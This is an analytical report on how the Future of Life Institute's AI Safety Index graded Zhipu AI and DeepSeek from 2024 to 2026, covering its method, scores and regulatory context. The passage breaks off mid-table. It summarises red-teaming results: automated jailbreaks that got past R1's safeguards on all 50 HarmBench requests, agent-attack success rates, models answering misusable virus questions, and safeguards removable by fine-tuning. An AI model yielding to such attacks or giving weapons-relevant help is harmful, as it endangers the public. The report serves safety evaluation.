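# How the AI Safety Index Graded Zhipu AI and DeepSeek

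## How the Index works and what the two companies scored

The AI Safety Index is a report card on the safety practices of leading AI companies. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, has published four editions: December 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. Outside experts give each company a letter grade in six areas, and FLI averages those into an overall grade. The highest overall grade so far is a C+. According to FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2024), Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who is FLI's president, said at the launch that the Index was meant to show the public how the companies were doing on safety.

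Zhipu AI is a Beijing company that makes the GLM language models. FLI has called it Z.ai since December 2025. DeepSeek, also a Chinese company, makes the R1 and V4 models. Both companies have released models with open weights, so anyone can download a model's parameters, run it and modify it. FLI has graded Zhipu AI in every edition of the Index, and DeepSeek in every edition since July 2025.

FLI picked the first six companies for their expected ability to build the most powerful models by 2025. It included Zhipu AI partly to make the Index representative of leading companies worldwide, according to Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). Zhipu AI's GLM-4 had the lowest score of the six flagship models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. FLI added DeepSeek in the July 2025 edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer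 2025* (2025), citing the company's efficient model training and growing influence in Chinese AI.

The selection rule has since become more formal. For the December 2025 edition, FLI took the companies behind the ten best models on the same leaderboard, which included Zhipu AI, DeepSeek and a third Chinese company, Alibaba Cloud. For July 2026, FLI also required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when FLI checked in April 2026, before DeepSeek released V4. FLI kept it for one more edition, citing its continued investment in research toward superintelligence (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, 2026, section on company selection).

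### From evidence to a grade

The raw material of the Index is a set of indicators. An indicator is a single practice or test result, such as whether a company pays outsiders to report vulnerabilities. FLI sorts the indicators into six domains, and each domain gets its own grade. The July 2026 edition had 37 indicators:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators) deals mainly with dangerous-capability evaluations, which are tests of whether a model could help with severe harm such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and with outside checks on them.
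- Current Harms (9) takes in scores on safety benchmarks, watermarking of AI output, user privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (4) looks at a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for, what level is unacceptable and what it then does.
- Existential Safety (4) is about plans and research for controlling AI as capable as humans or more so.
- Governance & Accountability (4) covers legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.
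- Information Sharing (10) ranges from technical disclosure and incident reporting to voluntary commitments and lobbying.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, a group of AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to develop a safety framework with thresholds for unacceptable risk, stronger safeguards at high risk levels, and conditions for pausing development if it could not manage the risks. All six companies in the December 2024 edition of the Index, including Zhipu AI, had signed. FLI is partly holding Zhipu AI to this commitment when it marks the company down in the Safety Frameworks domain for having no published framework.

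FLI's staff compile the evidence in tables called grading sheets, which contain a definition of each indicator, an entry for each company under it, and links to sources. Most of the evidence is public: technical documents on models, research papers, company policies, news reports and benchmark results. Since December 2025 the sheets have also included a summary of Chinese AI regulation. FLI cannot check most of what companies report and assumes that official statements are true. It also acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice. For a company like DeepSeek, this second problem is more serious than the first, because a grading sheet looks the same whether the company never ran a test or ran it without publishing the results.

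Companies can fill some of these gaps through FLI's survey. The first version had 85 questions on topics from cybersecurity to existential safety. FLI cut it to 34 for July 2025 and focused it on subjects that companies rarely disclose, such as whistleblowing policies, outside testing and internal use of new models before release. The December 2025 survey kept the same questions. The July 2026 survey had 35 and asked for more detail on financial and governance ties between companies and their outside evaluators. FLI prints the answers in an appendix and marks them in the grading sheets, so reviewers can tell a company's own account from other evidence.

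Zhipu AI is the only company to have answered the survey in all four editions. DeepSeek has answered none of the three surveys it could have answered. Among the other companies, OpenAI declined to take part in 2024 but has answered since, while xAI answered three times and then skipped the July 2026 survey.

The sheets and survey answers then go to a review panel of volunteer academics and nonprofit leaders. FLI chose mostly academics to limit conflicts of interest. Reviewers grade only the domains they know well. In each one, they give every company a letter from A+ to F and can add a short justification. In November 2025 they had ten days to grade.

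FLI asks reviewers to grade companies against an absolute standard and gives them a rough scale for each domain. On the December 2024 scale for Risk Assessment, a company got an F if it had not seriously engaged in assessing risk, a D if its assessments were too weak to gauge that risk, and an A only if it understood all the risks of its systems in detail, with outside verification. Cs and Ds are therefore unsurprising, and a company that has done some real work can still get a D.

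Reviewers decide how much each indicator counts within a domain, so one may give the most weight to whistleblower protection and another to company structure. The domains themselves are weighted equally, so the four indicators in Safety Frameworks together count as much as the ten in Information Sharing. Two of those ten cover whether the company answered FLI's survey and whether it endorsed FLI's October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. A company can therefore lose marks if it doesn't cooperate with the organization grading it or support that organization's campaign, although reviewers are free to ignore both indicators.

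FLI converts letter grades to numbers on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, with steps of 0.3 or 0.4 for pluses and minuses. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores. FLI keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed about a company.

Zhipu AI's result in July 2025 makes a good example. Its domain scores were 0.35 for Risk Assessment, 1.0 for Current Harms, 0 for Safety Frameworks, 0 for Existential Safety, 1.35 for Governance & Accountability and 1.0 for Information Sharing:

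(0.35 + 1.0 + 0 + 0 + 1.35 + 1.0) ÷ 6 = 0.62

Zhipu AI's overall score was low in large part because it scored zero in two of the six domains. It averaged 0.925 in the other four, below the 1.05 it needed for an overall grade of D-, which starts at 0.7.

FLI does not explain how it converts a score that falls between two letter grades, but its tables imply that a score takes the highest letter whose value it reaches. In July 2025, OpenAI got an F in Existential Safety with 0.67, while Google DeepMind got a D- with 0.77. The July 2026 edition has one apparent exception. Its running text gives OpenAI a C+ overall for a score of 2.28, although a C+ requires 2.3. The edition's scorecard and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) both give a C, so the C+ appears to be an error.

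Because there is no letter between F and D-, an F covers every score from 0 up to 0.7. Zhipu AI's 0.62 was much closer to a D- than to zero. If FLI rounded to the nearest letter instead of rounding down, every overall F it has given Zhipu AI or DeepSeek would be a D-.

### The overall results

| Edition | Zhipu AI | DeepSeek | Top score (Anthropic each time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1.11 (D), 4th of 6 | not graded | 2.13 (C) |
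| July 2025 | 0.62 (F), 6th of 7 | 0.37 (F), 7th of 7 | 2.64 (C+) |
| December 2025 | 1.12 (D), 5th of 8 | 1.02 (D), 7th of 8 | 2.67 (C+) |
| July 2026 | 0.88 (D-), 5th of 9 | 0.47 (F), 8th of 9 | 2.66 (C+) |

In mid-November 2026 the Future of Life Institute still listed July 2026 as the latest edition on its page for the Index.

Zhipu AI has outscored DeepSeek every time, by 0.25 points in July 2025, 0.10 in December 2025 and 0.41 in July 2026. It has also finished ahead of at least one American company in three of the four editions: xAI and Meta in December 2024, Meta in December 2025 and xAI in July 2026. DeepSeek has finished ahead of only two companies, Alibaba Cloud in December 2025 and the French company Mistral in July 2026. Anthropic has scored at least one grade point higher than either Chinese company in every edition.

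Small differences in rank deserve little weight. For December 2025, FLI required at least three reviewers per domain. If one of three reviewers raises a company's grade by one step in one domain, its overall score rises by about 0.02, which was the gap between Zhipu AI in fifth place and Meta in sixth. In July 2026, Zhipu AI led Alibaba Cloud by 0.01. The published figures are not exact either. Zhipu AI's six domain scores for December 2024 average 1.125, while FLI reports 1.11, though both are a D.

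### What changed between editions

A company's scores are harder to compare over time than they appear in the table, because FLI has changed the test, the graders and some of the rules.

FLI cut the number of indicators from 42 in December 2024 to 33 in July 2025, then raised it to 35 in December 2025 and 37 in July 2026. The July 2025 cut removed indicators such as carbon offsets and terms of service, and reduced those on safety frameworks from eight to four. In December 2025 FLI dropped two tests of how well models resist attack, one from the UK's AI Security Institute and one from the technology company Cisco, because it couldn't repeat them on newer models. It replaced them with a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. It also added three indicators on voluntary commitments, including the Seoul commitments, and moved lobbying from the governance domain to Information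 Sharing. In July 2026 it added indicators on serious incidents and military use. Military use had also been an indicator in December 2024.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) describes the December 2025 indicators as largely consistent with the previous set. By count that is fair, since 31 of the previous 33 carried over, some under new names. But dropping the other two did not affect all companies equally. In July 2025 the panel had singled out DeepSeek for its high failure rates in adversarial testing, and part of DeepSeek's later rise may have come from FLI dropping those tests.

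The panel has changed each time too:

- In December 2024 it had seven members: Yoshua Bengio, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Jessica Newman, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell.
- For July 2025 Bengio stepped back for lack of time and Kasirzadeh because of a family emergency. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT joined, which made six.
- For December 2025 Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, joined, which made eight. Zeng was the first reviewer based in China.
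- For July 2026 Robert Trager of Oxford joined, and Hadfield-Menell and Newman were no longer on the panel, which left seven.

Only Krueger, Maharaj, Revanur and Russell have served on all four panels. Since each reviewer sets their own weights and grades only some domains, a new member can change a company's score even if the company has done nothing new. The reviewers' grades are confidential, so the size of this effect can't be calculated.

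In December 2024 only, companies that did not engage with the survey lost one grade step in the domain then called Transparency & Communication. FLI told reviewers about the penalty and advised them not to count participation a second time. Zhipu AI had answered the survey, so it was not penalized. A step is usually worth 0.3 or 0.4 points in one domain, or about 0.06 overall. That is too little to explain Zhipu AI's fourth place, since it finished 0.36 points ahead of xAI, which had also answered. FLI had also planned a small bonus for Zhipu AI and xAI as smaller companies with weaker models, but dropped it for simplicity. Since July 2025, answering the survey has been an ordinary indicator that reviewers weigh as they like.

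Both companies' scores changed even when their listed flagship models did not. FLI listed GLM-4 as Zhipu AI's flagship in both December 2024 and July 2025, while the company's score fell from 1.11 to 0.62. It listed R1 as DeepSeek's flagship in both July and December 2025, while DeepSeek's score nearly tripled.

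## Zhipu AI's grades and its survey answers

Zhipu AI's grade for Risk Assessment has swung from a D+ to an F, back to a D+ and then to another F. Over the same period the company never published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. These were its domain grades in the first three editions, with scores for the first two:

| Domain | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
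| Risk Assessment | D+ (1.55) | F (0.35) | D+ |
| Current Harms | D+ (1.50) | D (1.0) | D |
| Safety Frameworks | F (0.35) | F (0) | D- |
| Existential Safety | F (0) | F (0) | F |
| Governance & Accountability | D (1.18) | D+ (1.35) | D |
| Information Sharing | C (2.17) | D (1.0) | C- |

### December 2024: credit for answering

The reviewers called Zhipu AI's risk assessment less comprehensive than that of the leading companies. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the company had tested whether GLM-4 could help with cyberattacks or manipulate people, but not whether it could help with biological weapons, act autonomously or scheme against its developers. It also had not tested a version without safety filters, which matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out. The company had no bug bounty for model vulnerabilities, and FLI found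 no trials measuring how much the model helps people do harm.

In its survey answers, Zhipu AI said it had worked with an outside firm, Hangzhou NetEase Literature Technology, on dangerous-capability evaluations and on audits of its training data, from which it removes potentially harmful material. It said independent experts had also assessed risks through a Delphi process, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and revise them after seeing the group's answers. The company also said it assesses risks before training a model and forecasts which dangerous capabilities might appear.

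These answers give little detail. FLI wanted to know how much access outside testers had, how long they worked, what they covered and whether they had conflicts of interest, but for Zhipu AI it could record only the tester's name and the general purpose of the work.

Still, Zhipu AI's survey answers seem to have helped its score in this domain. Meta had published tests for both cyber and biological risks and had run trials with human participants, but it had not engaged with the survey's specific questions, and it scored 1.50, just below Zhipu AI. Answering was not enough by itself, since xAI named two outside testers in its survey response and scored zero.

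In Current Harms, the panel gave Zhipu AI credit for not training on users' conversations by default. Anthropic was the only other company with this policy. Zhipu AI also said that it watermarks everything its models generate and has five researchers working on more robust methods, but reviewers noted that it didn't seem to document this on its website. Its test results were weaker. On TrustLLM, a benchmark of more than 30 datasets, GLM-4-Plus had the lowest average of the six companies' models, 0.696 against 0.721 to 0.757 for the others. It also came last on privacy, which the benchmark judges by the model's behavior rather than the company's data policy. Its safety score was close to the others and slightly ahead of xAI's Grok-2. Neither of the two jailbreaking leaderboards FLI used had results for Zhipu AI.

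Zhipu AI's C for transparency, a score of 2.17, was its best grade in any domain that year, and only xAI scored higher on transparency. Anthropic got 1.63 after losing a grade step for not engaging with the survey. Without that penalty it would have scored about 2.0, still below Zhipu AI.

Much of what Zhipu AI described in this domain was disclosure to the government, and little of it reached the public. The company said it tells the government about large upcoming training runs and, before releasing a model, shares its test results and its reasons for accepting the remaining risks. It also said it reports security breaches and AI incidents. It had published one page on GLM-4's safety tests, as part of a technical paper, while Google DeepMind had published a 29-page paper on dangerous-capability evaluations alone. Reviewers were concerned about lobbying by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta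 against safety laws. FLI had no information on whether Zhipu AI lobbied at all, which may have helped its grade.

Zhang Peng, Zhipu AI's chief executive, signed a statement in 2024 that AI might pose catastrophic or even existential risks within our lifetimes, and gave a speech on the need for research into aligning superintelligent systems. Tang Jie, the chief scientist, signed a similar statement later that year.

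None of this helped in Existential Safety, where Zhipu AI was the only company to score zero. It told FLI that it aims to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can rival or exceed human intelligence. FLI found no published strategy for controlling such a system, and the only technical safety research it found was one English-language paper on training models with human feedback. FLI doesn't say whether it searched for research in Chinese, so it may have missed some.

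For Governance & Accountability, Zhipu AI reported the following:

- Its board had no independent members.
- A director, the chief executive and a vice president made up its risk committee.
- The board trained for crisis response.
- An outside firm provided whistleblower protection services.
- Current and former employees could raise concerns with the board anonymously.

The reviewers gave the company's governance a D, calling it limited in scope and transparency. FLI's questionnaire had a separate box for a comprehensive whistleblower protection policy, and FLI recorded no such policy for Zhipu AI. The questionnaire also asked about anonymous reports to regulators and to an independent organization, but the whistleblowing channel Zhipu AI described led only to the company's board.

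The Future of Life Institute issued a corrected version of the report in May 2025. Zhipu AI's grades and its entries in the grading sheets stayed the same. One correction fixed a sentence on carbon offsets that had praised "Meta and Meta" instead of Anthropic and Meta.

### July 2025: an F for the same model

Two domains account for most of the fall in Zhipu AI's overall score in July 2025. Risk Assessment dropped by 1.20 points and Information Sharing by 1.17.

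The first drop happened because FLI found no dangerous-capability evaluations for GLM-4. Seven months earlier, though, it had credited the same model with two, on cyberattacks and manipulation, based on the GLM-4 paper and the company's survey answers. The most likely explanation is that FLI had relied on the survey, and that the shorter survey it used in 2025 didn't bring out the same information. FLI may also have defined such evaluations more strictly. Either way, the F is poor evidence that Zhipu AI had become less careful, though it does suggest that the company had published very little that a reader could check.

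The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey had 34 questions: 16 on whistleblowing, six on outside testing before release, three on the internal use of models, and nine on safety practices, frameworks and teams.

Zhipu AI received a poor overall grade even though it answered the survey. In July, the Future of Life Institute (2025) received responses from only three of the seven companies: Zhipu AI, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic ranked first overall without responding.

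### The missing safety framework

Signatories to the Seoul commitments were to publish their frameworks before the next AI summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Zhipu AI got its F in December 2024, before this deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published their frameworks, and the other three signatories in the Index all scored 0.35.

That F was slightly harsh by FLI's scale, which allowed a D for a framework still in development. xAI had told FLI that it was writing one and still got the same score as Zhipu AI and Meta. The reviewers also seem to have disagreed somewhat, since an average of 0.35 means that at least one of them gave Zhipu AI a grade above F.

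By July 2025, Zhipu AI had missed the deadline for publishing its framework, and its score fell to zero, meaning every reviewer who graded the domain gave it an F. Its grade rose to a D- in December 2025, although it had not published a framework. It still had not published one by July 2026, 17 months after the Paris summit.

This is the clearest failing in Zhipu AI's record, because the company set the standard for itself by signing. It is also one of the easier ones to fix. In December 2025 Meta and xAI, which had both published frameworks, got a D+ in this domain. A D+ instead of a D- would have added about 0.6 points to Zhipu AI's domain score and 0.1 to its overall score, enough to lift it from fifth place to fourth, ahead of xAI.

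### December 2025: partial recovery

Zhipu AI's overall grade returned to a D. The panel gave the company credit for letting outside evaluators publish their findings without censorship and for having a monitoring mechanism. The panel also noted that the company was preparing a plan for existential risk and that its leadership had endorsed FLI's statement on superintelligence.

The first of these is probably the most valuable. A company that pays for outside testing and controls what the testers publish can hide a bad result, so a right to publish makes the testing much more informative. The value of that right depends on whether any testing happens and how thorough it is.

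The Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu AI a D+ for Risk Assessment, the best grade in that domain outside the top three companies. Its D for Current Harms was lower than the D+ that Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud each received. Its grade for Existential Safety remained an F, even though it had a plan in preparation.

Zhipu AI also got a C- for Information Sharing, the same grade as DeepSeek, which had not answered the survey. If answering helped Zhipu AI in that domain, other factors offset the gain. Cooperating with FLI seems to help mainly through the content of the answers, and the benefit shows up in other domains.

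### July 2026: stronger models, lower grades

Seven months later, Zhipu AI's grade had fallen to a D-, with Fs in Risk Assessment and Governance & Accountability. It had published neither a safety framework nor a whistleblowing policy, though the panel judged it more transparent than its Chinese peers. The two Fs lowered an overall grade that would otherwise have been around a D. An F is worth less than 0.7, so the other four domains must have averaged at least 0.97 to produce the overall score of 0.88.

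Zhipu AI may well have the reporting channel it described in 2024, run with an outside firm, even though it hasn't published a whistleblowing policy. But employees need to know whom the channel covers, which concerns qualify and what protection it gives against retaliation, and so do outsiders trying to judge it. Without a published policy, outsiders have only the company's statement to rely on.

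Zhipu AI's 2024 answer that its board had no independent members is probably out of date. The company listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and the exchange requires at least a third of a listed company's directors to be independent. Zhipu AI still received an F after the listing.

The F for Risk Assessment is more worrying than the one in July 2025, because the company's models are now much more capable. Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2 with open weights on June 16, 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's center for evaluating AI models, found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The model's overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber abilities to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

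CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards and the security of agents built on it, so outsiders can do some of the testing that a developer has not published. But CAISI finished on July 8, three weeks after the release. That is too late to prevent misuse of an open-weight model, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. In 2024 the reviewers criticized Meta for releasing the weights of its most powerful models, arguing that malicious users could easily strip out the safeguards, and the same argument now applies to Zhipu AI.

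### The military allegations

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu AI to its Entity List, so companies need a license to export American technology to it. The department said the company's AI research was advancing China's military modernization. Zhipu AI said the decision had no factual basis.

The department did not publish its evidence, so outsiders have little information beyond the accusation and the denial. The listing shows that the US government considered the concern serious enough to act on, but not what military work, if any, the company has done.

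The listing came a month after the first edition of the Index, in which FLI had recorded no information on military uses of Zhipu AI's models. If the allegation is true, it would only partly set Zhipu AI apart from its American competitors, because the December 2024 grading sheets listed defense or intelligence work involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and military contracts at Google.

### No public reply

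Zhipu AI does not appear to have commented publicly on any of its grades, in English or Chinese, or to have published a safety framework since the July 2026 edition. Its survey responses are the nearest thing to a reply. The company is willing to describe its practices when FLI asks, but it has published few of the documents that would let others check them.

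## DeepSeek's grades without a survey response

DeepSeek has never answered FLI's survey, so reviewers have had only public evidence to grade it on. Its overall grade rose from an F to a D and then fell back to an F. These were its domain grades, with scores for the first two editions:

| Domain | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | F (0) | D (1.00) | F |
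| Current Harms | D- (0.85) | D+ (1.67) | D- |
| Safety Frameworks | F (0) | F (0.55) | F |
| Existential Safety | F (0) | F (0) | F |
| Governance & Accountability | D+ (1.35) | D (1.14) | F |
| Information Sharing | F (0) | C- (1.74) | D- |

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) kept DeepSeek in the July 2026 Index even though the company had no top-ten model. This exception was for one edition only, so DeepSeek will probably need a top-ten model to stay in the Index. FLI graded DeepSeek's V4, which came out too late to count for selection but before FLI stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026.

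### July 2025: zero in four domains

For Risk Assessment, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) found no tests of whether R1 could help with biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, speed up AI research or scheme against its developers. DeepSeek's 22-page technical report on R1 had nothing on safety evaluations. FLI also found no outside testing before release, no trials measuring how much R1 helps people do harm, and no bug bounty. Zhipu AI had published almost as little, but its technical report had a page on safety tests, and the company scored 0.35.

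Neither DeepSeek nor Zhipu AI had published a safety framework, and both scored zero, even though Zhipu AI had broken a promise to publish one and DeepSeek had never made such a promise. For Existential Safety, FLI searched DeepSeek's websites, papers and public statements for a plan to control highly capable AI and found nothing. The panel found no technical research from the company on extreme risks.

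A zero for Information Sharing may seem odd for a company that gives its models away. But the domain had six indicators at the time:

- publishing the standing instructions a company gives its model
- publishing a description of how the model should behave
- reporting to a G7 scheme on AI safety
- answering FLI's survey
- reporting serious incidents
- warning the public about extreme risks

None of these gave credit for releasing weights or explaining how to train a model. DeepSeek's openness lets other people use and study its models, but the company had told the public very little about the models' risks.

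DeepSeek's best domain was Governance & Accountability. Its score of 1.35 was higher than those of Google DeepMind and Meta, which lost marks for lobbying against safety laws and for past retaliation against employees. DeepSeek probably benefited from having no such record. Zhipu AI got the same score as DeepSeek even though it had answered FLI's many questions on whistleblowing, so those answers don't seem to have helped it much.

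### The Cisco jailbreak test

DeepSeek scored 0.85 for Current Harms, the lowest of the seven companies. FLI listed the grade as a D on its scorecard but as a D- on the domain's page. The D- is correct because a D starts at 1.0.

The most damaging evidence came from researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania. According to the Future of Life Institute, they picked 50 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection. The requests covered six kinds of harm, including cybercrime, misinformation, and chemical and biological weapons. The researchers used automated attacks to try to get past each model's safeguards, and they succeeded on all 50 requests with R1.

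| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% |
| Meta Llama 3.1 405B | 96% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 86% |
| Google Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 26% |

R1 and Llama differed by only two of the 50 requests, too few to show that R1 was worse. R1 and o1-preview, the other reasoning model in the test, differed by 37, far too many to be chance. Neither this test nor the other adversarial test FLI used that year covered Zhipu AI's models, so DeepSeek may have scored lower than Zhipu AI partly because it had been tested.

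R1 did better on other benchmarks. On HELM Safety, a set of five tests run by Stanford, it scored 0.87 out of 1, just ahead of xAI's Grok 3 at 0.86. On AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests it should refuse, R1 scored 0.53, compared with 0.51 for Grok 3 and 0.85 for OpenAI's o3. Yet xAI scored higher than DeepSeek in Current Harms, at 1.5, most likely because of the Cisco result and DeepSeek's open weights.

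### Open weights: a risk and a privacy benefit

The panel had earlier objected to Meta's open weights, and in July 2025 it made the same objection to DeepSeek's and Zhipu AI's. The Future of Life Institute found nothing in R1 to stop people from removing its safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further). But the panel gave all three companies credit for privacy, because people can run an open-weight model on their own machines without sending their data to the developer.

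I think both points are right, but they apply to different users. The full version of R1 is too large for an ordinary computer, so the privacy benefit goes mainly to organizations with their own servers. People who use DeepSeek's app don't get it, and by default DeepSeek trains on what they type.

FLI advised DeepSeek to fix R1's "extreme jailbreak vulnerability" before its next release. This would help against casual misuse but would not stop someone willing to retrain a downloaded copy. For an open-weight model, what it can do without safeguards matters more than how well it resists jailbreaks. Dangerous-capability evaluations can measure that, but FLI had found no such evaluations for R1.

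### December 2025: a D for R1

DeepSeek's overall score rose by 0.65 points in December 2025, although FLI was still grading R1. Information Sharing and Risk Assessment accounted for about 70% of the net rise.

The Future of Life Institute credited DeepSeek's employees with speaking more openly about the risks of frontier AI, and the company with helping to set standards for managing them. Both probably raised DeepSeek's score most in Information Sharing, which covers public warnings about extreme risks and, since that edition, engagement with policy. They are fairly weak evidence of safe practice, since a company can help write a standard without testing its own models against it. Neither raised DeepSeek's score in Existential Safety, which stayed at zero.

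By then DeepSeek had also published a safety report on R1, in the supplementary material to its September 2025 paper in *Nature*. The company had tested the model on public and in-house safety benchmarks, in several languages and against jailbreaks. It rated the safety of R1 alone as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and higher when R1 ran with DeepSeek's separate risk control system. It also acknowledged that R1 was vulnerable to jailbreaks and that fine-tuning could weaken a public model's safeguards. These had been the panel's two main complaints in July.

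The paper came out about seven weeks before FLI stopped collecting evidence, so it may have helped DeepSeek get its D for Risk Assessment, but FLI still advised the company to publish "basic model evaluations." DeepSeek mostly reported on whether R1 gives harmful answers, not on whether those answers would help someone make a weapon.

At least two things besides any change at DeepSeek likely raised its Current Harms grade. FLI had dropped the Cisco test, and reviewers gave Chinese companies credit for practices that Chinese law requires, such as labeling AI-generated content. In July, FLI had found no watermarking at DeepSeek.

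### July 2026: an F for V4

DeepSeek's grade fell in all four domains where it had received a D or better in December. Its overall score of 0.47 was still slightly above its July 2025 score. That average implies a total of about 2.8 points across the six domains. The two D-minuses can account for at most 2.0 of those points, so at least one of the four Fs scored above zero this time.

For Risk Assessment, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) checked five areas of dangerous capability and recorded "Not Mentioned" for V4 in each. It also found no outside testing before release and no bug bounty. In these tables, FLI linked to Zhipu AI's technical report on GLM-5 but not to any DeepSeek document, so readers can't tell which DeepSeek publications it searched. V4 had been out for less than eight weeks when FLI stopped collecting evidence, and anything DeepSeek published later could not count.

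DeepSeek still had no safety framework of its own. Like Zhipu AI and Alibaba Cloud, it had signed a Chinese industry pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments. Signatories promise to put a leader in charge of AI safety, set up specialist teams and monitor the systems they deploy. One reviewer dismissed such pledges as "generic." DeepSeek got an F for Safety Frameworks, while Zhipu AI and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, partly because reviewers recognized that they had dedicated safety teams.

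In Current Harms, the panel said DeepSeek and Mistral did much worse than the other companies on safety benchmarks. DeepSeek's results were more mixed than that, since V4 scored 0.78 on AIR-Bench, well above R1's 0.53 and about level with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3.

On HELM Safety, V4 scored 0.80, down from R1's 0.87. The whole drop came from BBQ, a test of social bias, where the score fell from 0.97 to 0.49. The jailbreaking score rose from 0.47 to 0.68. BBQ counts an answer only if it matches the expected text exactly, so a model can fail by using the wrong format. Gemini probably scored 0.00 for this reason. Its published average of 0.87 is only possible if that zero is excluded, and without BBQ, V4's average would be 0.885.

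V4 did badly on the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks, with the second-worst average of the eight models tested, ahead of only Mistral's. When V4 was working as an agent, attacks on it succeeded about 91% of the time, compared with about 42% for GPT-5.5. V4 also got the worst possible score on a test of whether models refuse expert questions about viruses that could be misused. The models from Google, Zhipu AI, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did about as badly. The test shows that V4 is willing to answer but doesn't show whether its answers are right. The result is still worrying for a model that anyone can download, especially without published tests of what V4 can do in biology.

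FLI included older events in its indicators on serious incidents and military use. It listed a database that DeepSeek had left open to the internet, exposing more than a million records, including users' chats. It also listed a cyberattack on DeepSeek. FLI dated the attack to January 2026, but the Reuters report it cited is from January 2025.

The evidence of military links varied in quality. The state-owned defense company Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's AI, and Chinese military hospitals have used its models too. Neither shows that DeepSeek cooperated, because anyone can use an open-weight model without asking. A US official made the more serious allegation that DeepSeek had given China's military and intelligence services access to more than its open models. DeepSeek did not respond to questions about this. The panel's published comments don't suggest that military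 use affected DeepSeek's grade, since reviewers explicitly weighed the issue only for Anthropic.

### Undisclosed work and work not done

The exposed database shows why DeepSeek's silence is hard to interpret. Researchers at the security company Wiz found the database, but DeepSeek listed no security contact, so they sent messages to every address they could find or guess. According to the Future of Life Institute, DeepSeek never replied, but the database was locked within about half an hour, so someone had evidently acted on the warning. DeepSeek may also have run safety tests that it has never described, which the Index could not count.

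In its July 2026 survey response, Zhipu AI told FLI that it had commissioned no outside testing before releasing GLM-5. DeepSeek did not respond, so FLI could write only "No public mention." Unlike Zhipu AI's answer, that entry leaves open whether any outside testing was done, but both companies got an F for Risk Assessment.

FLI defined an F in that domain as "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled." Outsiders can reasonably conclude that DeepSeek has no credible assessment, because they can't rely on tests they have never seen. But missing documents don't establish that serious harm is uncontrolled, since that depends on what happens inside the company.

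Reviewers still have a good reason to grade a company harshly when it doesn't disclose its work. If they assumed that unpublished work was adequate, a company with bad test results would do better to hide them. DeepSeek could also have settled some of these questions with little effort by answering the survey, even without publishing full test results.

The reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing evidence in Governance & Accountability. Some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three companies got an F. FLI gave DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba Cloud three identically worded recommendations: publish a safety framework, do proactive safety research and set up a whistleblower policy. It listed progress alongside the recommendations for Zhipu AI and Alibaba Cloud, but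 not for DeepSeek.

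## Whether the grades misread China's regulatory system

One objection to these grades is that the Index rewards things American companies do and Chinese companies mostly don't. Anthropic and OpenAI write their own safety policies and publish their test results. Zhipu AI and DeepSeek answer to regulators, and before they can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, they must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the government. They must also label what their models generate. The public sees little of this process, so a company could do a lot of safety work for its regulator and FLI's staff would still find nothing to record.

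In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called its own method "rather Western-centric" and said this might lower the Chinese companies' scores. It said the Index gives extra weight to self-governance and information sharing, which are far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. Chinese companies also had less reason to regulate themselves, because China already had rules on generative AI and the US and UK did not. FLI added that language barriers might have affected its reading of Chinese sources, and that several indicators barely applied to Chinese companies. It didn't name those indicators, but one was probably reporting to a G7 scheme, since China is not in the G7.

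The July 2026 edition gave critics a better argument. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Yet Anthropic got a B- for Safety Frameworks and DeepSeek got an F. Critics can argue that a promise a company can withdraw whenever it likes shouldn't earn a higher grade than Chinese laws a company has to obey. Whether they are right depends on what those laws cover.

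### What the Chinese rules cover

FLI sorts Chinese rules into five kinds, which differ in legal force and in whether they deal with catastrophic risks:

| Kind of rule | Example | Legal force | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
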